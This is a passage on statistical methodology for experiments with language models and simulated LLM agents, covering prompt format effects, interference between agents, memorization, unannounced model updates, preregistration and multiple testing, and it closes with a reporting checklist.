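For a claim about language models in general, the unit of analysis is the model. The usual corrections for clustered data work badly when each model is a cluster and there are so few of them. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that comparisons of 11 to 20 models produce false positives 8% to 12% of the time when the nominal rate is 5%. Lin advises treating results from fewer than five models as a description of those models only. That advice would apply to many of the experiments discussed so far.

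### One question at a time or all at once

An estimate also depends on procedures that many researchers hardly consider part of the prompt. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave four models 25 budget problems. In each, the model divided 100 points between two accounts that converted points into money at different rates. In the risk version, chance decided which account paid out. In the social version, one account belonged to the model and the other to another player.

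The researchers scored each set of 25 choices for consistency on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means one stable set of preferences could explain every choice. A score of 0.75 means, roughly, that the budgets would have to shrink by a quarter before the choices stopped contradicting each other.

In the baseline, the model received one problem at a time and could see its earlier answers (a multi-turn dialogue). One variation put all 25 problems in a single prompt (a single-turn dialogue). Another kept the multi-turn dialogue but replaced free numerical answers with a list of 21 options. The table gives average scores from 100 simulations per condition.

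| | One at a time | All at once | Listed options |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
| **Social** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

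The two small models score within or above the range of averages from experiments on people when they are given one problem at a time, but three of their four scores fall below that range when they are given all the problems at once. The procedure also changes which of the two looks more rational about risk.

Wang and colleagues also report that six of the eight differences between single-turn and multi-turn dialogue are statistically significant. These include GPT-4o's rise of 0.006 and DeepSeek's rise of 0.001 in the social version. When a model gives almost the same answers every time, even a trivial difference becomes significant, so the number of significant results is a poor measure of how much the procedure matters.

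They suggest that a single prompt leaves less room for step-by-step reasoning. That is plausible, but the prompt is also much longer and requires 25 answers in one reply. Access to earlier answers probably doesn't explain the difference, because a model that writes 25 answers in a row has the earlier ones in its context.

Answer format also mattered in a second set of tasks, which included the dictator game. Listing 21 options significantly changed the average decision in 11 of 20 combinations of model and task. Wang and colleagues recommend multi-turn dialogue because it is closer to how people make a series of decisions. They recommend free-form answers because a list of options made some models less consistent and may trigger recall of training data or reveal the purpose of the experiment. A deployed agent is better tested in the format it will be used with.

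Gai, one of the co-authors, has since registered a counterpart with human participants, also titled *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Gai, 2026). It will assign 300 people to see the budget problems all on one page, one per page with earlier answers visible, or one per page without them. Another 200 people will play the games with either free answers or listed options. The registration lists an end date of September 15, 2026 and contains no results. If people also become less consistent when they see every problem at once, the effect is not limited to small models. The version without earlier answers is a useful addition because the experiment on models had no equivalent.

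### When agents affect each other

The notation Y_i(1) and Y_i(0) assumes that each outcome depends only on its own treatment. This is safe for separate calls to a model, but not for agents that trade or talk. In a town of 100 agents, the outcome for agent i is

Y_i(d_1, d_2, …, d_100),

where d_j is the treatment of agent j. Statisticians call this interference. If an agent loses its memory and stops visiting a café, the café's owner earns less even though nobody changed the owner.

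*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulates a town on the map of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents work shifts, buy food, run businesses and set prices, usually for two simulated weeks. They made 2.44 million decisions across 91 runs, but the test of whether memory matters had only six observations. Each observation was a pair of runs that started from the same random seed, with the memory tools removed from every agent in one of the two runs.

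Without memory, median wealth was 4.1% lower and inequality 0.4% higher, but neither difference was significant. With only six pairs, an effect can be significant at the 5% level only if all six differences have the same sign. If memory has no effect, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, which gives 64 equally likely patterns of signs. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/64, or 0.031, when all six signs match. If even the smallest difference has the opposite sign, the p-value is at least 4/64, or 0.063. A real 4% fall in median wealth could therefore easily go undetected.

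Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that their failure to detect an effect of memory does not show that there is none. They are less careful in their list of contributions, where they write that "model choice, not memory, drives behavior". To support the part about memory, they would need enough runs for the interval to exclude any effect large enough to matter.

Only replacing the model affected every outcome. In nine pairs of runs, switching from Qwen3.8-27B to gpt-oss-20b lowered median wealth by 22.9%, raised inequality by 5.8%, and more than doubled the failure rate of economic actions. For each of the eight outcomes, the p-value was 2/512, or 0.0039, the lowest possible with nine pairs.

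However, the swap was a compound treatment. To make gpt-oss-20b work reliably, the researchers doubled its output limit, turned off a form of memory compression and added a step that repaired the names of actions. Running Qwen with the larger output limit would show whether that setting contributed. The result also can't be used to identify which property of the two models is responsible.

The same paper reports a placebo test with six pairs of runs that differed only in which agents were linked to which places. Two of the eight outcomes in the results table reach the lowest possible p-value, although the text describes the results as null. Failures of economic actions fell by 15.5%, and the number of actions rose by 9%. Swapping the model changed both outcomes considerably more, so the results of the swap probably hold, but small changes in either outcome should not count as evidence of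 an effect.

Researchers can also randomize within a run. In another test, Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents and compared them with the other 80 in the same town. This removes differences between towns, but it still allows interference, because money the recipients spend may reach the others. The recipients still held about 97% of the money almost two weeks later, so little of it can have reached the comparison group.

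Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, studied conversation instead of trade. In each run, eight copies of one model, in two separate groups, discussed a budget for 30 rounds and then answered an unrelated personality questionnaire. Their answers shifted about 0.18 points per trait more than those of copies given the same briefing but no discussion. The researchers tested this difference by treating each run, rather than each agent, as one observation. In one scenario, all eight runs with discussion shifted more than any of the five without. Only one of the 1,287 ways to divide 13 runs into groups of eight and five produces that pattern, so the p-value is 0.0008. Treating the 104 agents as independent would have overstated the evidence.

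Their explanation is less certain. Copies that wrote a similar amount of text alone shifted about three-quarters as much as copies with a partner, and the difference was not significant. Runs are a better unit to count than agents because agents in the same group talk to each other, so one unusual remark can influence several of them. Copies that never communicate stay independent, however much each one changes.

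### Remembered experiments and changing models

Researchers can check whether a model has memorized a published result by asking the model for it, as Horton did with GPT-3. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), the model receives a paper's reference and main claim without the data, and an estimate within 0.05 standard deviations of the published effect counts as a sign of possible memorization. Rewording protects against memory of exact phrases, but according to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), protecting against more diffuse memory requires new material. In an economic game, researchers can change the payoffs so that the remembered answer would be wrong.

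A model can recognize an experiment without reproducing its results. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reports that two models usually identified the trust game, in which one player sends money and the other decides how much to return, but neither behaved like the original participants.

Companies can also update a hosted model without changing its name. If a researcher runs the control prompts in March and the treatment prompts in June, the estimate combines the effects of the treatment and any update in between. Zheng and colleagues disclose that their DeepSeek runs with discussion used one model name, their runs without it used another, and they did not record the exact versions. The effect of discussion they estimate for DeepSeek could therefore be partly due to a difference between versions.

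If a company updates a model during an experiment, the change can bias the estimated effect, even at temperature zero. Researchers can reduce this risk by requesting a fixed version where the company offers one and by alternating treatment and control calls, so that an update affects both equally. Repeating some control prompts at the end will reveal larger changes.

### Choosing prompts and counting tests

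Model calls are cheap, so it is easy to try many versions of an experiment and report only the one that worked. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that the number of versions multiplies with each choice. Five wordings, four models, three temperatures and two ways of extracting the answer make 120 versions. If the treatment has no effect, about six of them will be significant at the 5% level.

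Some of these choices look too minor to report. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) gives the example of whether to present questionnaire items all at once, in groups or one by one. A similar choice lowered Qwen's score from 0.980 to 0.739.

Preregistration (publishing the plan before collecting the data) limits this freedom. Since researchers often need to experiment with prompts first, Lin suggests registering in two stages, first for prompt development and then for the final experiment. In their simulated town, Regmi and colleagues excluded a run with 56 tourist arrivals because their registered minimum was 56.5. They also ended up with nine runs per condition instead of the planned 30, and replaced other planned tests with tests of memory and model choice. Because they disclosed these changes, readers know to treat the memory and model-choice results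 as more exploratory.

A study with many outcomes needs a stricter significance threshold for each. Under the Holm procedure, the smallest of m p-values must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. With the town's eight outcomes, the first threshold is 0.00625. Six pairs of runs cannot produce a p-value that small, however large the effect, but nine pairs can. Lin recommends naming one or a few main comparisons in advance and labelling the rest exploratory.

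Discarding answers can bias a comparison too. If a sentence about fairness in the prompt makes a model refuse the most contentious tasks, dropping the refusals leaves the treatment group with less contentious tasks than the control group. Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 published experiments, and only four reported how many answers were invalid.

### What a study should report

- The exact model version, its settings and the dates of the calls.
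- Every prompt, including those the researchers tried and dropped, along with the raw answers.
- The number of templates, tasks, models and independent runs, as well as the number of calls.
- How much the effect varied between templates, and whether the interval covers only those tested or others like them.
- How many questions each conversation contained, and whether the model chose from a list.
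- The share of invalid answers in each condition.
- Which comparisons the researchers planned in advance, and how many they made in total.
- For a null result, the largest effect that the data cannot rule out.
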